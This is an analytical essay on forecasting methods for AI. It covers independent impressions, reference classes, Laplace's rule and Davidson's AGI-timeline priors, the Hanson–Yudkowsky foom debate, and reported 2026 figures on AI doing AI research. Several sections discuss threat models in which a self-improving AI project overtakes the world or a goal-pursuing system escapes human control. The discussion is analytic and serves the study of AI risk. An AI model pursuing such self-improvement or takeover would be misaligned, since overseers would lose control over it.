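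*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* measures anchoring in each person. Participants make an estimate, compare it with an anchor and then estimate again. Their score is the distance they move toward the anchor divided by the distance between their first estimate and the anchor. Someone who goes from 30% to 39% after seeing an anchor of 60% scores 0.3.

The anchors in these experiments are arbitrary, so any movement towards them is a mistake. A colleague's credence, however, is evidence, so moving towards it is a problem only if the number a researcher calls her independent impression still includes some of that movement.

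### Ways to make an impression more independent

Karnofsky recommends occasionally doing what he calls a *minimal-trust investigation*, in which you stop relying on other people's judgment and study a narrow question until you can keep up with the experts on it. In GiveWell's early years, he helped do this for the claim that insecticide-treated nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. He read the main review of the evidence and many of the original studies, some of them old and hard to find. The usual case for the nets mostly held up, but he came away with more doubts about whether nets distributed today work as well as those in the studies.

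That investigation took at least dozens of hours and perhaps hundreds. Karnofsky says that 99% of what he believes still depends on trust. He uses the investigations partly to decide whom to trust. He finds people who reason well about the part of a subject he has examined and relies on them for the rest. This should improve his all-things-considered credences, but it doesn't make his opinions on the rest any more independent.

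The researcher in the example could rerun the published experiment on larger models. She could also investigate how often developers find unintended goals in current systems, but she would still have to guess how well her findings applied to much more capable ones.

Writing down an estimate before reading anyone else's takes much less effort and works well for new questions, but it is less useful to someone who has been reading about AI risk for years. An early estimate also isn't always independent. Barnett considers a case where Ash sees Violet's answer before trying the problem. Ash's first credence then favours no, and she discovers only later that her own reasoning leads to yes. A written record of Ash's first credence would therefore reflect Violet's answer.

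A researcher can also list the premises she has taken on trust. One commenter on Salamon and Rayhawk's post suggested doing this aloud in a group. Each person gives the reasons for a belief, then the reasons for those reasons, so the others can see where their disagreement begins. The main limitation is that people list only the premises they notice. Nobody in the researcher's office would question her 90% credence that developers won't correct the goal, so she should include someone from a group that thinks differently.

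### An experiment on stated impressions

Researchers could measure how much other people's opinions still affect a stated impression by adapting Sandberg and colleagues' second experiment. They could ask people who work on alignment to predict the unpublished results of AI experiments, choosing questions on which one respected expert has said 20% and another 80%. Everyone would read the same description of each experiment. Some participants would see no expert's credence, and the others would see one of the two, chosen at random. Half of those who saw one would give their all-things-considered credence, and the other half would give their independent impression.

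Suppose that all-things-considered credences averaged 38% among people who saw an expert's estimate of 20%, and 62% among people who saw an estimate of 80%. The experts' estimates differed by 60 points and the participants' averages by 24, so 40% of the difference carried over. If the participants' stated impressions averaged 44% and 56%, a difference of 12 points, then 20% carried over, and people had removed only half of the experts' influence. Fully independent impressions would have the same average in both groups. If people overcorrected, the group that saw the higher estimate would give lower impressions on average.

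The all-things-considered credences would show whether the experts had influenced anyone at all, which is what went wrong in the juror experiment. Random assignment would work better than asking each person for an estimate before and after seeing the expert's number, because people could remember their first answer and repeat it. If answers to a question had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 points. They would need about 270 in each group to detect a difference of 6 points, so in a field as small as alignment they would probably have to ask each person many questions.

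This experiment would not detect concepts and standards that participants had absorbed years earlier. To study those, a training programme could assign newcomers to mentors at random and, after several months, ask for their independent impressions on questions that none of the mentors had discussed with them. It would need to ask before the newcomers could talk to one another. If people with the same mentor gave more similar answers than people with different ones, the mentors would have passed on more than their opinions, and setting aside the mentors' stated credences would not make the newcomers' impressions independent.

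## Whether reference classes can forecast events without close precedents

A researcher who can't tell which of her opinions came from her colleagues could try forecasting from past cases instead. Anyone who looks up how long her company's last ten safety evaluations took will get the same figures, regardless of who mentored them. But to forecast human-level AI, she first has to decide what counts as a past case, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that too.

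### Students and their deadlines

In one of the best-known experiments on this kind of forecasting, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The students who finished had predicted an average of 34 days and took about 56. Only 30% of the whole group met their best-estimate date, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

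The students' forecasts still contained useful information. Those who expected to finish later than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew how late such theses usually are could have combined the details of each case with the record of the group by multiplying each estimate by about 1.6.

Few people make this correction unprompted. In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, and only 7% were about how earlier work had gone.

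Buehler and colleagues then tested what happens when people do consider the past. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

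| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Connected the past with this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past made no real difference to the students' forecasts. Connecting it with the present task removed the optimism but did not make the forecasts more accurate, because students now overestimated about as much as they underestimated.

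The students would have predicted less accurately by relying on their past alone. They said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. Half had one week and half had two, so a forecast based on that habit would have averaged about 9.2 days. They took 6.7, which would have made the forecast 2.5 days too pessimistic, while the group with no prompt was only 1.3 days too optimistic. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises people to ask how long broadly similar projects took, ignore whatever is special about the present one and accept the answer. That advice would have failed here, perhaps because an hour's tutorial was easier to fit in than most assignments, or because the students misremembered. In another experiment, observers who predicted other people's finishing times relied more on past experience and overestimated.

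A study of Christmas shopping fits the usual account better. People who described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning made people more optimistic without making them finish earlier.

### Railways and world politics

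The homework and shopping forecasts covered periods of a few days to a couple of months. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, has applied reference classes to forecasts that cover years. *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains that he simplified Kahneman and Lovallo's method by comparing the projected and actual costs of past projects.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In 2004, Flyvbjerg helped write guidance for Britain's Department for Transport that used such figures to correct new estimates. Under that guidance, railway planners should add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for a four-in-five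 chance. The correction works whether past planners were overoptimistic or deliberately underestimated costs to win approval, though planners who expect it could lower their estimates further.

In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler writes that reference class forecasting has improved accuracy for large construction projects, but says only that it may help people with personal projects.

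A planner also has to include unremarkable projects in the reference class. People remember the Sydney Opera House and the Channel Tunnel because they went so badly, and a class made of such cases would suggest that any big project will cost at least double its forecast. The Opera House was supposed to open in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million, nearly 15 times as much. The builders of the Channel Tunnel forecast £4.9 billion, and by 1994 expected to spend at least £10 billion.

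The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested similar advice on world politics. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of forecasting tournaments. The team randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The training covered several techniques at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reference classes. Also, most of the questions had answers within about a year.

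Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts made decades ahead about inventions that did not yet exist.

### Every case belongs to many classes

Even the researcher with ten past evaluations can get conflicting forecasts from different reference classes. Suppose four of the ten took more than nine months, which suggests a 40% chance that the next one will. Three of the ten used outside testers, and two of those three took more than nine months. The present manager ran five others, and only one of those did. The new evaluation will have both outside testers and this manager, a combination the company has never tried. Her estimate is 40%, 67% or 20%, depending on which class she uses.

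Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, called this the problem of the reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A LessWrong commenter later gave much the same advice for AI, suggesting the overlap of the proposed classes. In the example, no case belongs to both classes, and the two classes lead to different forecasts. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases, and if the researcher describes her evaluation in enough detail, it will be the only member of its class.

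Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief. A theory of probability that guides what to believe about a case has to specify which facts about the case to use, and the probability changes with the facts chosen. A theory that allows any consistent set of credences avoids this only by giving almost no guidance. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so that 67% given outside testers and 20% given this manager are both correct. He concedes that this leaves open which one to act on.

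### Reference class tennis

The LessWrong user taw used a very broad reference class to dismiss the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky usually means explosive growth in intelligence as AI systems improve themselves. taw argued that people have believed many times that a new world was coming, and that such beliefs have a success rate of 0%. taw said the same of beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which these things were likely.

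Readers soon found some precedents. Farming, factories and computers had each changed the basic conditions of human life, and European colonists had seemed nearly omnipotent to some of the people they met. Hanson had already put AI in a class with farming and industry, on the grounds that each had sped up economic growth.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the first designs made by human minds instead of evolution, and conclude that people who expect things to continue roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. But he thought the exercise was pointless, because people could claim to have chosen the right class only after seeing what happened. They would say AI had resembled the origin of life if it improved itself abruptly,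 or that the whole idea had resembled a failed prophecy if nothing happened.

He was objecting especially to people who name a reference class and then treat further argument as a bad habit. The experiments justify relying on the class alone when a student who has repeatedly handed in essays a day before the deadline promises to finish the next one eight days early. Her next essay will be much like her earlier ones, as if drawn from the same barrel. But AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from another, so the experiments don't justify ending the argument once someone has compared AI with farming.

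In the comments, Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop the argument and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other reasons. The two then had much the same disagreement about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was the record of past contacts. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict very peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky suspected that people usually start with a conclusion and then search for a reference class that supports it.

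Another reader defended broad classes for long-range forecasts. The reader argued that people had repeatedly predicted that shortages of coal, food or oil would stop economic growth, while anyone who had looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2% or 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking and mentioned nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet. The reader answered that none of these had changed the long-run growth rate. Both could be right, since a class may predict economic growth well without predicting a new weapon.

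taw's class has a further weakness. It consists of beliefs, so it is evidence about how far to trust people who announce a new world. It would be a good reason to ignore someone whose only evidence was her own conviction. It has much less bearing on a claim that rests on measurements of what machines can do, because few of the earlier believers had anything of the kind.

### Seventy failures

Even a perfect record of failure doesn't justify a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

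(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If 200 beliefs in the coming of a new world have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. The rule follows from assuming that, before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely.

To apply Laplace's rule of succession to human-level AI, suppose that each calendar year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, was one trial. All 70 trials so far have failed. The chance that the next year also fails is 71/72. If it does, the chance that the following year fails is 72/73, and so on. Multiplying ten of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of ten more failures is 71/81. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

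But researchers build AI, and there are far more of them than there were in 1956. Someone might reasonably count units of research effort instead of years. If the next decade will contain as much effort as all the years before it, 70 failures lie behind us and 70 trials lie ahead. The chance of success is then

70 / (70 + 70 + 1) ≈ 50%.

This comparison would be right if effort had always grown by a little over 7% a year. If effort had always grown by 20% a year and continued to, the next decade would contain about five times as much effort as the whole past, and the chance would be about 84%.

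The starting date also matters. A person who thinks serious attempts began only in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, would count 14 failed years and get 10/25, or 40%. Using shorter time periods barely changes the estimate. Counting 840 failed months instead of 70 failed years gives 12.5%.

Everyone who makes these calculations agrees about the history, but they disagree about whether the chance of a breakthrough depends on how much time has passed or how much work has been done, and about which work was relevant. A forecaster must answer these questions from her own model of how inventions come about before she can count any trials, so her figure partly reflects her inside view.

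### Davidson's careful version

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, worked through these choices in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He began with a fault in Laplace's rule. If each calendar year counts as a trial, the rule implies that someone in 1956 should have assigned a probability of 1/2 to human-level AI within a year and 10/11 within ten years. Part of the 12% for the next decade comes from that implausibly high starting point.

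Davidson instead chose the probability *f* that the first year of trying would succeed. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next *m* is

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's answer. To find a better value, Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists had deliberately tried to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured a value of about 1/300 and took values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 seriously. After 70 failures, a value of 1/300 gives a 10/379 chance of success in the next ten years, or 2.6%. The ends of his range give about 0.9% and 5.6%.

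Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in research effort and in computing power, which generally produced higher figures. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as an initial estimate for someone who had not yet considered what AI systems could do or what experts expected. The forecast is now only of historical interest, but its range is still informative because his highest figure was 18 times his lowest, even after he had replaced the worst assumption in Laplace's rule and compared several definitions of a trial. He also had to choose the reference classes he used to address the rule's arbitrary starting point.

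### Electricity or a new species?

A more recent dispute is about what kind of thing AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put it in a class with electricity and the internet, and contrast their view with accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations adopt even excellent inventions slowly. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electricity had done little for measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

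The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, including in professions where one would expect caution. Its own scenario also depends on AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, a process with no close parallel in the history of electricity. Motors could not redesign factories, but if AI systems can do much of the work of adapting a business to AI, the main cause of the old delays becomes weaker.

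These classes suit different questions. How quickly hospitals will start using a new diagnostic system is a question about organisations, and many past technologies offer evidence on it. Electricity offers little evidence on whether a system that pursues its own goals would stay under human control, since motors have no goals. Those who fear the worst sometimes compare AI with the arrival of humans among other animals. That comparison involves a more capable agent, but companies design and test AI systems before releasing them, and nobody did this with early humans.

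In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI might leave the class that Narayanan and Kapoor put it in, and the record of electricity can't settle that.

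### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky's barrel suggests a test for when to trust a reference class. The forecaster should choose the class before she knows what it implies, the class should contain many cases, and the new case should resemble the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other.

Fixing the reference class in advance protects a forecaster from choosing the answer she wants. She can write down the rule for including a case and ask someone who doesn't know her view to collect the examples. This is easy for safety evaluations but nearly impossible for AI as a whole, because everyone in the debate already knows that a list of failed prophecies and a list of industrial revolutions support opposite forecasts.

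The fewer cases a reference class contains, the less confidence it can justify. Suppose a forecaster finds three earlier general-purpose technologies and all three took decades to spread. Laplace's rule still gives a one-in-five chance that the next one won't. If she had found 30 and all of them had spread slowly, that chance would be about 3%.

Likeness is harder to judge, but she can partly check it by removing one past case at a time and trying to predict it from the rest. If the predictions fail, the cases have too little in common for her to forecast from them. If they succeed, she still has to decide whether the new case is more unusual than the ones she removed. Yudkowsky has proposed calling the comparison an analogy when the new case is more unusual. One reader objected that the difference is only a matter of degree, since even the claim that this year's Christmas shopping resembles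 last year's is a judgment. That is true, but few people would dispute the judgment about shopping, whereas people arguing about AI disagree mainly about whether it resembles the past cases.

A forecaster can use reference classes in the ordinary way for some questions about AI, such as how long a safety evaluation will take or how late a data centre will open. For the arrival of human-level AI, she would do better to present each class as an analogy, say which feature makes it relevant, and adjust her credence a little in response. If she averages several classes, she should publish the weights, because they come from her own judgment.

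## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on self-improving AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about reference classes for AI in October 2005, on a mailing list about future technology. Yudkowsky had written that nothing in the past resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to support an outside view, so no one could hope to predict its date correctly. Hanson replied that this claim had a reference class too. He suggested collecting every case in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it, then counting how many of the events happened and how long they took.

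In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) answered that a reference class invented for the purpose does not provide an outside view. Kahneman's curriculum team had an obvious reference class, and an expert could tell them how earlier teams had fared. But Hanson already had a good idea of what his class would show when he proposed it. Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of supposedly unprecedented predictions, so anyone compiling one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis.

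Even a fair list would mainly have shown how far to trust the people who make such predictions, as would the class of failed prophecies that taw later proposed. By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about AI itself.

### Could one project overtake the world?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in 2008, when both wrote for Overcoming Bias. They argued about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it went from nearly powerless to able to take over the world within days or weeks. Participants called this "foom".

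Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would bring almost unprecedented risks, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. But Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Both also believed, in principle, that honest reasoners who trust each other shouldn't keep disagreeing. Someone who trusted them equally could have averaged 1% and 10% to get 5.5%, or taken the geometric mean of the odds to get about 3%. Yudkowsky preferred to look for the intuitions that had led them to such different answers.

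### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from the growth of the human economy. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output seemed to have grown at a steady rate for very long periods before switching to a much faster one. He gave round figures for these growth modes in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

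| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every

15 years / 60 = 3 months

at the slow end, or every

15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

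at the fast end. The article gives a shorter range, from a week to a month, which is closer to the results of the 1998 paper. In the model Hanson preferred there, the world was still in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry, and the industrial mode's own doubling time was only 6.3 years. Applying the earlier speed-ups to that figure gave a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise", but much of the precision came from his choice of formula. A second model he fitted divided the period since 1730 into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and implied a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The two models fit the history about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% for the first and 1.8% for the second, so the same data were consistent with a next doubling time of either nine days or four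 years.

His method gave an equally imprecise date for the change. Industry had already doubled more times than hunting or farming had, which suggested that the next mode was overdue. If he compared industry with the growth of animal brains, which had doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, the change would come by about 2075. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

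Even so, Hanson's forecast was for very fast growth. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million times larger in a year. He and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the world at a speed most people would find absurd, and they disagreed mainly about whether one project would get most of the benefit.

Hanson argued in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that pioneers had gained a smaller advantage with each new growth mode. Information had become easier to share, so others could copy an innovation before its inventors displaced them. Economies had also come to depend on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on everyone else. Fewer generations also passed during each doubling, so pioneers had less time to outbreed their rivals.

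He conceded that this last reason depended on how long a generation lasts, and software can copy itself far faster than people can have children. A reader also pointed out that farming methods and machines are easy to copy, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky replied that history was a poor guide when the causes behind it were about to change. In *The Weak Inside View*, posted in November 2008, he said that the right method depends on the problem:

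- When every part of a system behaves predictably, you can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. Engineers plotted the path of the first moon rocket before they launched it.
- When a case closely resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, as with students' essays, you should use the outside view.
- When something new changes the underlying causes, you can only think through those causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments heavily favour one side. He called this the *weak inside view*.

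Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing speed doubles about every 18 months. He was happy to extend that trend from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produce the trend, so he didn't expect it to stay the same if minds that ran a million times faster took over their work. At the old rate, chips would become about 100 times faster in ten years, even though their designers would have had the equivalent of ten million years to think. He was confident that progress would speed up, but would not say by how much.

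One reader objected that chip designers already designed each generation of chips on faster computers, yet the doubling time had not shortened, because each generation was also harder to design. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to resolve this disagreement.

The effect of faster designers depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If each doubling of chip speed took 10% more thinking than the one before, a million-fold increase in the designers' speed would keep progress above its old pace for about 145 doublings, because 1.1^145 is about a million. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, the advantage would be gone after about 20. The reader was right that faster designers don't guarantee a lasting change in the trend, but Yudkowsky's rough conclusion holds at first in both cases.

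Another reader complained that a prediction without a date is very hard to refute. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't give numbers he didn't have. He also wondered how often the weak inside view had beaten a simple extrapolation when the two conflicted, and could not think of a historical case. Hanson had only two earlier speed-ups in economic growth to work from, so neither man's method had much of a track record on such questions.

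### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky reasoned about causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he said that everyone uses abstractions, which are descriptions that keep some details and leave out others. You need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but you need its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Neither description is deeper than the other, and each is useless for the other purpose.

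Hanson preferred to analyze machine intelligence with the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on different cases. Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few other people had adopted. Hanson thought people should test new theories on familiar cases first. For instance, someone with a theory of how Einstein reached his great insights should check whether it explains ordinary insights before relying on it for geniuses.

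Yudkowsky responded in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that Hanson had to explain why farming, industry and self-improving AI belonged in one group. He thought that using the word "singularity" for all three was almost all of Hanson's argument. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to know that other people who drank it died. The other is to know enough chemistry to work out that it will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it.

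Yudkowsky added that people use their knowledge of causes when they choose an abstraction. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a thin ten-foot pin, which has little of either but would be very annoying to carry, as anyone can see by imagining it.

Hanson replied that his grouping was not arbitrary, because Yudkowsky was describing a system whose abilities grow as it accumulates knowledge, and economists had studied many such systems. Yudkowsky objected that human brains of roughly the same design had done the thinking in all of them. In one well-known growth model, for example, people create new ideas by combining three old ones. Ten ideas give 120 combinations and 20 give 1,140, but nothing in the model makes people better at choosing among them.

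According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson answered that every model leaves things out. Economists often use a single quantity for labour, which covers the number of workers, their thinking speed and their training. Yudkowsky doubted that these were interchangeable. Software managers know that a team with a hundred times as many programmers cannot match what the original team could do with a hundred times as many years.

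Part of the dispute was over how much testing an idea needs before anyone relies on it. Hanson's demand for well-tested ideas protects people from plausible new theories, most of which are wrong. But no one could have tested a theory on an economy whose workers redesign their own minds, because no such economy had ever existed. To apply a well-tested model to that case, Hanson had to assume that the model would still hold, and no one had tested that assumption either.

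### Improvements that lead to further improvements

Hanson grew impatient waiting for Yudkowsky's main argument, so he wrote a version himself in *AI Go Foom*. A machine can rewrite all of its software and redesign its hardware, while people can change their brains very little. The machine should therefore improve itself faster than people can, and the smarter it gets, the faster it should improve. If its growth rate is high enough, it could overtake the rest of the world in a few days.

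Yudkowsky argued somewhat differently, from *optimisation*, which is any process that finds rare good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. Natural selection produced cats, but cats have not made natural selection work better. People invented writing and science, which helped them think, but their brains have kept much the same structure since before they began to farm. Past growth therefore came from improvements in what human minds produced, while the design of those minds hardly changed. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its own ability to make further improvements.

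He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

Whether self-improvement takes off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose an AI finds a change that makes it 10% better at AI research, and each improvement leads to one half as large. The gains are then 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which total a little over 20%. If each improvement instead leads to one at least as large, the gains continue until something else limits them. Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to be either nearly flat or explosive, because smooth growth would require the feedback to fall within a narrow range.

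Hanson tried to test the theory against history. He took it to imply that the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than anything since, with smaller effects from writing and science. But the speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry seemed similar in size. He added that writing could hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

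Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into the theory and that growth was a poor measure of optimisation. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the wolf population will fall. Hanson then asked what data *could* support the theory. Yudkowsky replied that he needed less evidence because he was making only rough predictions.

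That is a fair defence of the prediction that AI progress will speed up at some point, but a weaker defence of foom, which also requires the gains to come within weeks and stay with one project.

### How much can one team do alone?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both tried to explain the career of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team create better tools. By 1968, the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any group could have improved its own tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind, it was this one. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

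Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools sped up only a small part of the team's thinking. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he couldn't improve the part of the brain that thought of it. Making a tool 50% better improves a team's performance by 2.5% if the tool accounts for 5% of that performance, and by 25% if it accounts for half.

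Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what had happened to Engelbart, so his case couldn't settle the question. But their explanations point to measurable facts about AI projects. One is how much of the progress a project relies on comes from its own work. In Sotala's summary, a team that produces 1% of the progress it uses gains only 0.5% from becoming 50% more productive. A team that produced half of the progress it uses would gain 25%. Another is how quickly rivals can copy a team's discoveries. Someone could measure both without deciding whether AI resembles farming.

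LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued about whether the pioneers of machine intelligence would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. The audience leaned slightly towards Yudkowsky before the debate and was almost evenly divided afterwards.

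In a post about the event, Hanson said the main issue was whether researchers had yet to discover a few very powerful insights into the *architecture* of thinking, or the general design of a mind. If so, a team that found one could build an AI that was better at finding the next, and might get far ahead of everyone else. He doubted this because he thought a mind's power came mostly from its *content*, the many things it knows about particular subjects, which one team would find much harder to collect by itself.

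### What has happened since

Neither foresaw how people would build today's leading systems. In 2008, Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be *emulations*, made by scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Yudkowsky thought programmers were more likely to write an AI directly. Companies instead train large neural networks on huge amounts of data. The importance of data supports Hanson's emphasis on content, but the same general architecture can learn law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

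Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go within days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought its rapid progress and simple design supported his side of the debate. Hanson replied that people had long built simple, general tools that far outperformed humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, without getting close to general intelligence.

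Yudkowsky has also said that deep learning scaled sooner than he had argued it would. This supports his position in one respect, since a simple method produced large gains. But people achieved most of those gains by adding computing power and data, while foom requires an AI to improve itself. Hanson was still unpersuaded in 2014, when he titled his response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "I Still Don't Get Foom".

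By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who was leading.

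Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of pace. Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure suggests why. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads now took no time at all, while the rest took as long as before. The company would finish everything only

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double its pace this way, Claude would have to remove half of the work. Having AI write most of the code doesn't achieve that if researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

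Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and better models now exist than the ones the agents used.

But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also in September, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This doesn't contradict the company's finding, because AI can help to build its successor long before each improvement leads to another equally large one. A reader who saw only Amodei's statement, though, might think explosive feedback had begun, which the evidence doesn't show.

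So far the gains have also been spread across several companies, as Hanson predicted. In early September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of AI ability. This is only weak evidence against foom, since Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead *after* its AI could do most of the work of improving itself, and people still direct most of that work.

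Using the weak inside view, Yudkowsky correctly expected AI to start contributing to its own development. The history of farming couldn't have given him a reason to expect this. But the weak inside view gave him little basis for predicting when it would happen or how much it would speed up progress. Hanson's emphasis on small improvements and shared knowledge has fitted the period so far. His more striking forecast, of an economy that doubles within weeks, has not come true, but he allowed until about 2075 for the change to begin.

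Researchers could start to test the remaining disagreement by tracking how many months the leading company is ahead of its rivals as AI takes over more of the research. If the lead stays about the same while every company speeds up, that would favour Hanson. If the company whose AI does the most research pulls steadily further ahead, that would favour Yudkowsky, provided it hasn't simply bought more computing power than the others. The test needs companies to publish comparable figures on how much of their research AI does, and it may give little warning if most of the change comes at the end.

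## Models of mechanism against evidence from behaviour and trends

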